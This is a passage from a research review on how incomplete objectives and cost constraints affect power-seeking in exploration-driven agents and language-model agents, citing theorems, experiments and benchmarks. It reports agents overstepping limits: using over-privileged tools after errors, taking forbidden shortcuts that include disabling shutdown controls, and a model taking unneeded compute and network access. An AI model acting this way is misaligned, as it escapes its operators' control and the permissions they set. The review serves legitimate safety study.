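A designer's cost list may be incomplete, and so may the objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective is certain to end badly. They describe the state of the world with L attributes, which measure the things people care about. People's utility U rises with each attribute. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

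Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer's utility is the sum of four quantities: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention and page space are limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose none of the four attributes can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 3 while diversity and well-being start at 6, for a utility of 18. As the system raises the two measured attributes and lowers the other two, utility climbs to its maximum of 20, when all four equal 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. Utility has by then fallen to 14.1.

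Theorem 1 generalizes this by showing that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If some diversity remained, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed attention to raise revenue. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This final state isn't necessarily bad for people, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the result can become arbitrarily bad. For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any level u, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, as long as some missing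 attribute can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

The proof considers the states in which people's utility is at least u. By compactness, one of these states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can get a higher score by slightly lowering an attribute the proxy omits and raising one it includes. No state with utility of at least u has a score that high, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must push utility below u.

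Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because a minimum on an attribute the proxy omits may limit the harm. In one example, the world has only happiness and beauty, and a robot that maximizes happiness alone raises total utility from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible level, even though proxies can do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth suggests a simpler condition, that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are now.

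Coverage violates the assumption that the proxy always rises with its attributes. If the attributes are the shares of time in each room, giving more time to a room that already has more than the others lowers entropy. The robot in Theorem 1 can always improve its score by shifting a little more toward what the proxy includes, but a coverage seeker reaches an even split, where any shift lowers its score.

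The theorems also assume that the robot's gains and people's losses come out of the same limited resource. A coverage seeker divides up its own time, which people's well-being doesn't depend on. If the agent's state description records well-being in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the agent can control it, the agent keeps it at each level for an eleventh of the time. Well-being then averages 5 instead of staying at zero, though it is still zero for an eleventh of the time. If the state description leaves well-being out, the agent has no preference about it.

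Theorem 1 applies again when the agent and people compete for access. Suppose the 50 rooms behind the door are offices, and the staff lose any room the agent uses. The agent's maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of uncosted rooms it has, so each additional room raises that maximum. Its objective doesn't include the staff's access, so the agent gains by taking every office, including the last one.

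The last office adds only 0.0067 nats, so a lock that took more than about 1.8% of the run to open would protect it, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no penalty for effort. Banning the 40 hazardous rooms raises the last office's value to 0.0091 nats without protecting any of the offices, and the agent would now spend up to about 2.5% of the run opening the lock.

Adding the missing attributes to the objective doesn't guarantee a good result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include everything people care about but weight it differently than they do. One example is a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. If it weights these wrongly, it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

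The general result concerns the states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If people rate at least one of these states at some low level η or worse, there is a proxy that includes every attribute and still leads to an outcome no better than η. The result shows only that such a proxy exists, not that training is likely to produce it. For a coverage seeker, including the staff's access in the objective therefore helps only if the designer also gives it enough weight.

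Cross and colleagues also examine proxies that are wrong about only a few states. In their railroad example, an AI controls two switches. Together they have four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. If the AI is a powerful optimizer that rates the other three settings correctly but rates the crash highest, it will choose the crash. It would never do so if it rated the crash correctly.

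A coverage seeker with the same switches can cause a crash even without a wrong rating. Unless someone has put a cost on the setting that crashes the trains, the agent gives that setting a quarter of its time, the same as each of the others, and the trains crash the first time the agent tries it.

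## What have experiments with constrained coverage seekers shown?

Researchers have been training coverage seekers under cost limits since at least 2023. The agents learn to spread out while mostly staying within the limit. The experiments provide very little evidence about whether the limit changes how much power the agents gain, because there was almost no power for them to gain.

### Training an agent to spread out within a limit

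CEM, which Yang and Spaan published in 2023, was the first full case of a constrained coverage seeker and is now mainly of historical interest. They first had to measure entropy without counting visits to each state. Visits are easy to count in a building with numbered rooms, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state.

Their solution was an estimate based on nearest neighbors, which Mutti and colleagues had already used in MEPOL, an algorithm that maximizes state entropy without any cost limit. MEPOL runs the current policy, collects N states, and measures how far each one is from its k-th nearest neighbor. The farther apart the states are, the higher the entropy:

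H ≈ −(1/N) Σ log( k / (N·Vᵢ) ) + a constant that depends on k

Vᵢ is the volume of the smallest ball around state i that reaches its k-th nearest neighbor. The ball holds about k of the N states, so k/(N·Vᵢ) approximates how densely the agent visits that neighborhood. In a two-dimensional space, doubling every distance makes each ball four times as large, which raises the entropy estimate by log 4, or 1.39 nats. An agent gains the same amount when the number of rooms it can visit quadruples.

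MEPOL improves its policy by reweighting the states it has already collected by how likely a slightly different policy would have been to reach them. The estimate becomes unreliable if the two policies differ too much, so the algorithm changes the policy in small steps and then collects new states.

CEM adds an adaptive safety weight, ω, which plays the same role as the price λ in the derivation for the building. After each batch of runs, the algorithm updates it:

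ω ← max(0, ω + η × (average cost − b))

Here b is the budget and η is a step size. In one environment, b was 25 and η was 0.01, so a batch with an average cost of 125 would raise the weight by 1, and a batch with an average cost of 5 would lower it by 0.2.

A moving price can overshoot, so that the agent swings between breaking the limit and being too careful. In 2026, Wolf and colleagues replaced it with a fixed penalty in a method called Policy Gradient Penalty. The agent minimizes

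−H + β × (overspend)²

where the overspend is zero whenever the agent is within its limit. At each step, the algorithm estimates from a batch of runs how much time the agent spends on each state-action pair. It then calculates how a little more time on that pair would change the entropy and the penalty, and uses the result as a temporary reward.

Wolf and colleagues proved that, in a finite world and under some technical assumptions, the final policy comes within any chosen margin ε of the best possible entropy and exceeds the cost limit by at most ε in expectation. An earlier guarantee for a comparable method covered only the average over all of training, so going over the limit at one time could be offset by staying under it at another. The number of runs required for the new guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many. In a small grid world, batches of eight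 runs were enough in practice.

A squared penalty doesn't fully enforce a ban, because the penalty barely rises at first, while the agent gains a lot from its first moments in an unvisited room. Suppose the cost is the share of time spent in the building's hazardous rooms, the door is shut, and β is 100. Under its best policy, the agent still spends 1.8% of its time in those rooms.

If five hazardous rooms block the way to the door and β is 100, crossing them once incurs a penalty of 100 × 0.005², or 0.0025 nats. Reaching the new rooms adds about 0.62 nats to the agent's score, so it crosses. A β of about 25,000 would stop an agent scored on a single run. If the score is the entropy of the average over many runs, no fixed β is enough, because the agent can make the crossing arbitrarily rare.

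### How well the agents covered the safe areas

Yang and Spaan tested CEM in five simulated environments, with ten random seeds in each. Unsafe steps had a cost of 1, and all other steps had a cost of 0. Qisong Yang's *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the limits and the settings.

| Environment | What the designers penalized | Limit on average cost |
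|---|---|---|
| BasicNav, a flat area | Entering a hazard in the center | 10 in 1,200 steps |
| MountainCar, a car in a valley | Driving too far left | 0.5 in 400 steps |
| CartPole, a pole on a cart | Leaving a region of the track | 5 in 300 steps |
| PointGoal, a simple robot | Entering any of eight hazard zones | 25 in 500 steps |
| CarButton, a robot car | Hazard zones, wrong buttons and moving obstacles | 25 in 500 steps |

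The experiments compared CEM with three other algorithms. MEPOL had the same settings as CEM apart from the safety-related ones, so comparing their results shows the effect of the constraint. SAC-λ-RF maximized the randomness of the agent's actions under the cost limit, with no other reward. SAC-λ-IR added a bonus for states far from their nearest neighbors.

MEPOL explored very well in every environment but broke the limits. In the three simpler environments, where Yang and Spaan mapped the final policies, it covered the unsafe areas along with the rest. CEM kept within the limits and covered the safe areas well. The two SAC-λ agents also learned to be safe but were too cautious, and they did not cover BasicNav, PointGoal and CarButton well. Random actions can leave state entropy low.

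These maps fit the prediction that time no longer spent in hazards goes to uncosted states, but they can't confirm the predicted proportions because Yang and Spaan didn't report the share of time spent in each area. Those shares would be especially interesting to measure in MountainCar. In the standard version, a weak car has to rock back and forth to gather enough speed to climb, so a limit on driving left could also reduce how far the car gets on the right.

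In a cleaner comparison from the 2026 experiments, Wolf and colleagues used a grid with four holes in the middle. Each step in a hole had a cost of 50, every other step had a cost of −0.001, and the average cost could not exceed zero. This almost banned the agent from the holes, allowing about one step in a hole for every 50,000 elsewhere. The unconstrained baseline was the same algorithm with β set to zero.

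The constrained agent avoided the holes with only slightly lower entropy than the unconstrained agent, which did not avoid them. Over the last 1,000 rounds of training, 97% of the constrained agent's saved policies exceeded the limit by no more than 0.1, which corresponds to spending about 0.2% of the time in holes. Only 65% of policies stayed within that margin under an older method, which keeps adjusting the penalty for exceeding the limit.

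In a harder test, the agent controlled a cart with a hanging pole and had to keep the cart within two units of the center. It could reach many states only by swinging the pole up, and coverage was its only reward for doing so. Late in training, 86% of its saved policies kept the pole up for more than 60 steps, compared with 42% for the moving-price method, and 97% were within 0.1 of the limit, compared with 70%. Later policies used almost all the track the limit allowed, because this let them swing the pole up sooner.

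The swing-up is the closest thing to an unlocking action in these experiments, because a constrained agent learned a difficult sequence of moves that led to new states. But the agent has access to those states only while it keeps controlling the pole, which otherwise falls. Both methods in the comparison were constrained, so the results don't show whether the constraint made the agent more or less likely to swing the pole up.

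### Agents in teams

In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) trained teams of agents with a bonus for observations they had rarely made. They limited unsafe events such as collisions, either for each agent separately or for the team as a whole. In one set of tasks, several rovers had to observe the same point at once. In another, three agents faced an adversary that was also learning. In the third, different agents controlled different joints of one robot.

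On the rover tasks, the agents with the bonus and the limit did about as well as unconstrained agents and incurred roughly half the cost. When ten rovers had to work in groups of four, a shared limit worked better than separate ones. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of limit in two of the tasks with an adversary, and the shared limit did best in one of them.

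Some constrained agents without the bonus learned to stand still to avoid collisions and failed their tasks, while the agents with the bonus kept moving. Coverage seeking can therefore counteract the passivity that a strict limit can cause. This is useful to designers, but it also means they can't rely on a strict limit to keep a coverage seeker passive.

This comparison shows how the bonus affects agents under a limit. The unconstrained agents had no bonus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the limit's effect on novelty seekers. A fourth group with the bonus but no limit would have made that possible.

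### Preparing for a later task

Yang and Spaan also tested whether safe exploration helps an agent learn a task later. They used the policies from the first stage as guides for new agents, which had to reach a goal in PointGoal or press the right button in CarButton. A new agent imitated its guide more closely when its own behavior was unsafe, and the guide could take over when the agent began to act dangerously.

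With CEM's policy as the guide, the agents quickly earned high rewards and stayed safe during training. With MEPOL's policy, they also learned quickly but were not clearly safer than agents that started from scratch. The researchers had turned off the takeover mechanism for this guide because that policy was itself unsafe. With the overcautious SAC-λ-RF policy, the agents were completely safe but earned less than those that started from scratch.

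Of the measurements in these studies, this one comes closest to POWER. But POWER averages over many goals, and this test used only one in each environment. The test also measured how quickly an agent learned from a guide. The world was fixed, so a better guide did not give a robot more places to go.

### Other ways to make exploration safer

Some researchers use skill discovery, in which an agent learns many distinct behaviors without a task. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) says that methods that ignore context tend to produce dangerous or unwanted skills. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Zhao Yang (2025) gives the example of a simulated cheetah that learns to roll in every direction, when people would rather it ran.

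Zhao Yang's remedy uses a large pretrained model to score each state according to what people want, then adjusts the exploration rewards to match. The resulting agents avoided flipping, rolling and hazardous areas. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses people's preferences instead of a model's scores, in simulated rooms with hazards or a box to push. *COLLIE* (2026) guides the agent with a small number of human labels.

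A scoring model, unlike a cost list, can evaluate states that nobody listed. It could in principle give a robot a low score for being behind a locked door. Whether it would do so depends on what people ask it to judge, and the examples here concern unwanted movements and physical hazards.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) reverses the default in another way. Its method for training real robots starts with a hand-written set of safe states and treats all other states as unsafe. Every skill must satisfy this constraint. If the set described permitted rooms, the constraint would work like a cost for leaving a permitted region, but if it described only safe postures, the robot could go anywhere as long as it kept a safe posture.

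Wolf and colleagues also tried limiting how far an agent's behavior could depart from that of a reference agent, which always headed for the center of an open area. As they loosened the limit, the constrained agent covered the area more evenly. In its exact form, this limit would rule out any place the reference agent never visited, including rooms behind a door it never opened. In practice, they approximated the reference agent's visits with smooth curves that never quite reach zero, so going to such a place counts as a large departure but isn't forbidden outright.

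*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) also tested exploration near the edge of familiar territory. An agent with a reward designed to keep it moving along this edge covered it well, with a low rate of unsafe moves. An agent with a simpler reward that depended only on its state settled in one small area, as one would expect from the proof that no fixed reward generally reproduces the behavior of an entropy maximizer.

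### What the agents could gain

Cost constraints can affect how an agent expands its power only if the environment lets it expand. The table lists what the agents could gain or influence and what the researchers measured. It adds *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (2025), in which a safety filter intervenes when an agent exploring an unknown area chooses an unsafe action.

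| Experiment | What the agent could gain or influence | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Spaan | A vase to push and buttons to press | Entropy, cost, reward on later tasks |
| Wolf and colleagues | An upright pole, for as long as the agent balanced it | Entropy, size of violations, swing-ups |
| Aydeniz and colleagues | The movements of teammates and an adversary | Team reward, cost |
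| *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* | The position of a box | Match between skills and human preferences |
| *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework* | A map of the area | Map coverage, interventions by the safety filter |

None of these environments had a key, a credential, a permission or a supply that the agent could store. In CarButton, the buttons are part of the later task and don't open anything. The maximum occupancy agents described earlier, by contrast, had food to collect but no cost limit.

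The vase in PointGoal is a small example of an incomplete cost list. Yang and Spaan describe it as something to avoid, but the configuration in Qisong Yang's dissertation assigns a cost only to the hazard zones. The robot's sensors also detect the vase, so if those readings count toward entropy, the agent could raise its score at no cost by pushing the vase around.

Agents had the most opportunity to influence others in the team experiments. In one task, three agents chased a faster adversary and scored by touching it. Aydeniz and colleagues report that the novelty bonus was enough to produce cooperative behavior in this group of tasks. They didn't measure how much the agents restricted the adversary's movements, which would have shown their influence directly. None of the experiments in the table used the reachable set, empowerment or POWER as an outcome.

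A lower measured cost is therefore no evidence about power. Reporting coverage as well doesn't solve the problem, as two of the building's layouts show. All 40 hazardous rooms are in front of the door in one layout and behind it in the other, and opening the door takes almost no time in either.

| | Hazards in front of the door | Hazards behind the door |
|---|---|---|
| Time in hazards, no constraint | 26.7% | 26.7% |
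| Entropy, no constraint | 5.01 nats | 5.01 nats |
| Time in hazards, ban | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy, ban | 4.70 nats | 4.70 nats |
| Change in time behind the door | from 33% to 45% | from 33% to 9% |

The ban redirects the agent toward the new rooms in the first layout and suppresses its use of them in the second. Entropy and cost are the same in both layouts, so a researcher who recorded only those would miss this difference.

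### The missing experiment

The building could be made into an experiment with few changes. Researchers could train agents in a grid version where opening the locked door has no cost. Each agent's state would record only its location.

The agents should differ only in their constraint, which would be no limit, a 10% budget, a budget just large enough for one crossing of the hazards, or a ban. They would have the same algorithm, random seeds, run length and amount of training. Wolf and colleagues' baseline, which sets β to zero, already provides the unconstrained version of one algorithm. The ban would need a method that enforces it, since a squared penalty allows some hazardous steps.

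Every agent should be tested in several layouts, with the hazards in front of the door, on both sides of it, behind it, or blocking the way to it. The calculation predicts a different effect for each position, so results from a single layout could seem to support almost any general conclusion, depending on which layout was used.

In every run, the researchers should record whether the agent opened the door, how many rooms it could reach within a fixed number of steps at the end, and how much time it spent behind the door. They should count reachable rooms as if the constraint had been lifted. Averages alone would not be enough, since an agent might open the door in only some of its runs.

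Testing locks that take different numbers of steps to pick would make the results easier to interpret. With the hazards in front of the door, the calculation predicts that an agent scored on a single 1,000-step run will pick a 200-step lock only if it is constrained. A shift in the time spent behind an open door would be harder to detect, because it affects the score so little that training noise could hide the incentive. In the cart-and-pole experiments, the standard deviation of the final entropy was more than a quarter of its mean.

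An agent might also leave the door shut because it never discovered what was behind it. Constrained agents could do this more often because they explore more cautiously during training, and the result would look like suppression. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could start some training runs with the door already open. They could also calculate the best policy exactly, which is practical in a grid this small, and compare it with what the agents learned.

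Hazards might also push an agent toward the part of the building where the door is. A second door with nothing behind it would control for this. If constrained agents opened it as often as the real door, their behavior would not be evidence that they were seeking access.

The same design could test influence over others. Researchers could replace the hazardous rooms with the moving cart and gate from the earlier example, and record how many rooms the cart can still reach. If agents closed the gate more often with a collision limit than without one, the limit would have given them a reason to restrict the cart's movement.

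## Do penalties on named harms push other agents towards power?

Until somebody runs that experiment, the nearest evidence is indirect, because it comes from agents that pursue rewards or tasks instead of coverage. Unlike a coverage seeker, an agent with a task can stop once it finishes or gives up. It also has no use for more access than the task requires.

Few of these studies compare an agent's power with and without a penalty that leaves power out.

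### Agents that play text games

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) steered agents away from particular harms and measured the agents' power. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Each action has labels for harms such as killing, stealing and deception, and for its effect on the player's power. The researchers chose ten games with a wide mix of harms from the 30 reserved for testing.

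The power score is

Power = average over playthroughs of ( E_physical + E_money + E_well-being + E_social )

where each E adds up one kind of influence over every scene of a playthrough. E_well-being, for instance, covers influence on how well other characters fare. Each agent played a game ten times, and the researchers set the average score of a player who picks actions at random to 100.

One agent learned by trial and error to collect points, which the games often award for ruthless play. A second agent learned the same way but with an "artificial conscience". The training algorithm subtracted a penalty from an action's estimated value if a separate model rated that action as harmful enough.

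Other agents started from the first one, and the researchers steered them after training, one attribute at a time. For killing, they trained a classifier to recognize actions that involve it and turned its ratings into probabilities that favor the other actions. The steered agent then picks action a with probability

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

where α is the strength of the steering. Suppose the trained agent would kill a guard with probability 80%, and the classifier gives that action a probability of 10%. At half strength (α = 0.5), the steered agent kills the guard 45% of the time.

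| Agent | Total power | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 100 | 12.0% |
| Trained for points | 163.7 | 29.7% |
| Trained with a conscience | 106.3 | 27.7% |
| Steered at half strength | 96.4 | 15.6% |

Both methods seem to suppress power, but neither total shows what happens when a designer leaves power off the list of harms. The conscience penalized power-seeking itself, as well as immorality and damage to others' well-being. The steering total is an average over several agents, each steered on one attribute. It may include only the agents steered against one of the four kinds of power, not those steered against killing or theft.

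Much of the drop under steering also has nothing to do with what the agents were steered against. Mujtaba and colleagues tried steering the point-seeking agent in the opposite direction, toward the attributes instead of away from them. Total power still came out far below 163.7:

| Strength of steering (α) | Power when steered away | Power when steered toward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 103.1 | 108.8 |
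| 0.4 | 98.9 | 111.1 |
| 0.6 | 94.8 | 112.8 |
| 0.8 | 89.9 | 112.9 |

A likely reason is that mixing in a second set of probabilities makes the agent stray from the actions it had learned would earn points. At a strength of 0.2, its share of the points fell from 29.7% to about 19% whichever way it was steered. Only the gap between the two columns, which grows from 6 to 23 points, reflects the direction of the steering.

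The drop in money, the kind of power closest to acquiring resources, was not statistically significant. The unsteered agent's money score averaged 151 over the ten games, but with a standard deviation of 144.

Another agent in the study, the Oracle, used the true labels to avoid one attribute at a time, which gives a rough idea of what happens to unpenalized kinds of power. When it avoided one kind of power, its score for that kind fell to between 31 and 64, depending on the kind, but its total power averaged 89.4. Assuming the four kinds count equally and the average covers these same agents, the total would be about 87 if the other three kinds were exactly at the random player's level. So avoiding one kind of power seems to have left the others roughly unchanged, which would be persistence.

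### Harms that go with power and harms that replace it

The correlations between attributes are better evidence than the totals. Mujtaba and colleagues compared agents steered on different attributes and calculated how the scores correlated. Power fell together with killing, stealing, physical harm, and non-physical harm such as bullying. Deception and spying rose as power and violence fell.

The effect of a penalty on power may therefore depend on which harm the designer names. Penalizing killing would tend to reduce power but increase deception, while penalizing deception could increase both power and killing. The researchers think this is because scenes in the games are often written to offer a milder wrong as an alternative to a serious one. A player who won't kill a guard can lie to him instead, much as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument would predict.

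The effect of a penalty depends on how the harm relates to power, much as the position of the hazards mattered in the building. In these games, killing is often a step towards power, while deception is more often an alternative to it.

However, the negative correlations were weaker when the researchers steered agents away from attributes than when they steered agents toward them. Penalties steer agents away from attributes, so the results most relevant to penalties show less substitution.

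Some of the link between power and violence may also come from the labels. The physical power score depends on the physical impact of the player's actions, and killing somebody has a large physical impact. Theft likewise has an economic impact. An agent that kills and steals less could therefore score lower on power without losing any ability to act later. The score adds up the influence that the agent exerts, whereas the reachable set would also include access that the agent has gained but not used.

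The steering also affected more actions than a penalty on one harm would. The classifier for killing caught 94% of the actions that involved killing, but most of the actions it flagged did not. An agent that follows such a classifier also avoids many harmless actions, some of which may have led to power. A penalty on killing alone might reduce the agent's power less.

Prompting a language model gave similarly mixed results. The researchers had a small model, LLaMA 2 7B, play the games with and without an instruction to be good and not to lie, steal, harm others or be power-hungry. With the instruction, the model's stealing score fell from 91 to 80, but its deception score stayed at about 108 and its total power barely changed, going from 101 to 99. Its score for spying, which the prompt didn't mention, rose from 105 to 112. This comparison can't show the effect of leaving power out of the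 prompt, because the prompt named it.

### Training agents to refuse harmful requests

A closer test comes from language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, wrote 544 tasks that an agent can complete with any of six tools. Three of the tools have modest permissions, and the other three have more authority than the task needs. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager in a company's records through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which skips the usual checks.

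In each task, the first call to a modest tool returns a temporary error, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all three modest ones.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether ordinary safety training changes this behavior. They compared two small models with and without AgentAlign, an existing method that trains agents not to carry out harmful multi-step requests. They used a separate benchmark to score harmful behavior.

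| Model | Harm score | Premature use of powerful tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 67.4% → 10.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.9% → 6.7% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

The training targeted harmful requests, not the choice between permitted tools, so power was in effect not one of the named harms. Harmful behavior fell sharply in both models. Premature use of powerful tools fell a little in Ministral, which would be mild suppression, and rose in Qwen, which would be redirection. Chance variation in a sample of 544 tasks would rarely produce an increase as large as Qwen's.

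These results don't show that the penalty on harm caused the changes, because any further training might have had some effect. Yang and colleagues didn't compare each model with a copy trained for as long on neutral material. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) show why this comparison is needed in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They gave the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think the same 76 tasks at successive stages of its training, covering behavior such as evading shutdown, hacking and making copies of itself.

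Reasoning of this kind appeared in 25.0% of the model's responses after it had learned from example answers, and in 38.2% after training on people's or models' preferences between answers. The share rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, then fell to 11.8% by the end. These swings were larger than the changes in Ministral and Qwen, even though the researchers didn't add or remove a penalty on any harm. The absolute figures are uncertain because two AI judges agreed on only 69% of the responses on average, and on 55% at the 46.1% peak. The figures also describe what the model wrote rather than what it did with real tools.

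A model that learns to refuse harmful requests might also become more hesitant about harmless ones. Ministral refused none of the harmful requests in the safety benchmark before the training and 79.5% afterwards. If some of this caution carried over to harmless requests, Ministral would have called fewer tools of every kind, including the powerful ones, without learning to prefer modest tools.

Counting only premature switches can also make a delay look like restraint. An agent that tries each modest tool once before turning to a powerful one isn't counted, even though a second call to any modest tool would have worked. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the tasks and recorded these later switches too. When the tool descriptions stated how much authority each tool had, DeepSeek-v3.2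 switched prematurely in 5.7% of tasks, down from 18.6%. But the share of tasks in which it used a powerful tool at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. Ministral's small improvement could also be partly due to later switches.

### When the approved route fails

The errors in these tasks make a route look unavailable, at least briefly, but don't penalize its use. They had a much larger effect than the safety training. Parkinson and colleagues ran three small models with and without the errors. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model used a powerful tool at any point.

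| Model | No errors | Errors on first calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The two Qwen models used powerful tools almost exclusively in response to failure. Llama didn't respond this way, but this wasn't a sign of caution, since it often called a tool that didn't exist after its first error. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually tried each modest tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. It used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks, but it also completed only 19.9% of them.

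Repeated failures made switching more likely. In the original tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Across most models, the most common switches were to tools that carry administrator rights or bypass safety checks. Qwen3.5-397B used these two kinds of tools prematurely in 42% and 46% of the relevant tasks respectively, compared with 13% of tasks where the powerful tools affected more people or systems than necessary.

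Some agents also break an explicit rule against taking resources when nothing else works. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one task, the agent could cover a budget shortfall by moving credits from another team without approval. In another, it could submit a computing job under an account with a higher quota. Other shortcuts disabled the controls that would have shut down a machine or a training run.

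The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

In this study, the rules in the blocked condition explicitly forbade the shortcut rather than omitting it, so the models could obey them only by leaving the task unfinished. A coverage seeker under a ban on hazardous rooms is in an easier position, because it still has 60 harmless rooms and loses only part of its score if it leaves the door shut. The large effects of blocked routes therefore don't show how strongly a ban on some states would push it toward a door. They suggest that designers should check whether a constraint leaves an agent any acceptable way to do its job.

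Agents can also take resources when no penalty or blocked route explains it. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, describes training runs in which the model used computing capacity and network access that no task required. The developers report no earlier penalty that could have redirected the model, and they do not trace the behavior to a failed attempt at the assigned task. They built safety training data only afterwards.

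ROME's training rewarded success at tasks, so its behavior is evidence that an ordinary reward can be enough to produce such behavior. It can't show whether a penalty on other harms would have made the behavior better or worse. If the developers had added such a penalty first, somebody might easily have blamed it for behavior that would have happened anyway. The developers could make a useful comparison by training one version of the model with the new safety data and another without it, then measuring how often each took resources it didn't need.

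### Substitution among people

Criminologists have studied a similar problem, called displacement, for decades. If better locks or lighting make burglary harder on one street, burglars may move to the next street, wait for another time, or commit a different crime. But crime sometimes also falls in nearby places that the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) covers 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. The evaluations included 574 checks for whether crime moved elsewhere (displacement) or also fell beyond the measure's target (diffusion of benefits). Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. When displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved, according to the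 Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The common belief that blocked criminals simply go elsewhere is therefore wrong as a general rule.

The 26% is the share of checks with results consistent with displacement, not the share of prevented burglaries that happened somewhere else. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. Only 102 of the more than 200 available evaluations looked at either effect. CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, which covers research up to March 2021, also notes that few evaluations focus on unintended consequences.

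These rates also don't carry over to coverage seekers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could stop and report an error, but a coverage seeker can't do anything equivalent without losing score. The only open question is whether it shifts its time from hazardous rooms to places that give it more power.

Diffusion of benefits is more relevant if the agent is unsure where the penalties apply. A burglar who doesn't know which streets have cameras may avoid the whole neighborhood. Similarly, the agent in the building spent less time behind the door when it couldn't tell which rooms there were hazardous.

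Chemical bans resemble the coverage seeker's situation more closely than crime prevention does, because manufacturers usually still need something that does the same job. When regulators restricted bisphenol A in till receipts because of its effects on hormones, many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a close chemical relative. It was an easy replacement because it worked in receipts for much the same reasons, but a poor one because it raised similar concerns. A single case doesn't show how often substitution happens, but unlike a coverage seeker, these paper makers switched to the nearest replacement that the rule didn't cover.

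## Can power itself be given a cost?

The penalties discussed so far don't count power as a harm. A designer worried about the door could add power to the list of harms, penalize the agent directly for its abilities, or forbid everything that nobody has approved. These remedies affect the agent in the building very differently. The figures for the building are again this report's own calculations.

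### Adding the door to the list

Suppose the agent runs for 1,000 steps with a 10% budget, so it can incur at most 100 units of cost. Each step in one of the 40 hazardous rooms adds 1 unit, as before. The designer can now add a one-off cost for opening the door, or a cost of 1 for each step in the 50 rooms behind it.

| What has a cost | Time behind the door | Gain from opening (nats) | Longest lock worth picking |
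|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous rooms only | 40.9% | 0.546 | 22% of the run |
| Hazardous rooms, and 1 for opening the door | 41.0% | 0.544 | 22% |
| Hazardous rooms, and 100 for opening the door | 45.5% | 0.321 | 16% |
| Hazardous rooms and the 50 new rooms | 5.6% | 0.081 | 8.5% |

Giving the new rooms a cost greatly reduces the time the agent spends in them. The agent now divides 10% of its time equally among 90 rooms with a cost, so it spends 5.6% of the run in the 50 behind the door. But if opening the door is quick, the agent still opens it, because the first moments in an unvisited room are worth more than any fixed penalty. Its ability then grows exactly as much as it would have without the new costs.

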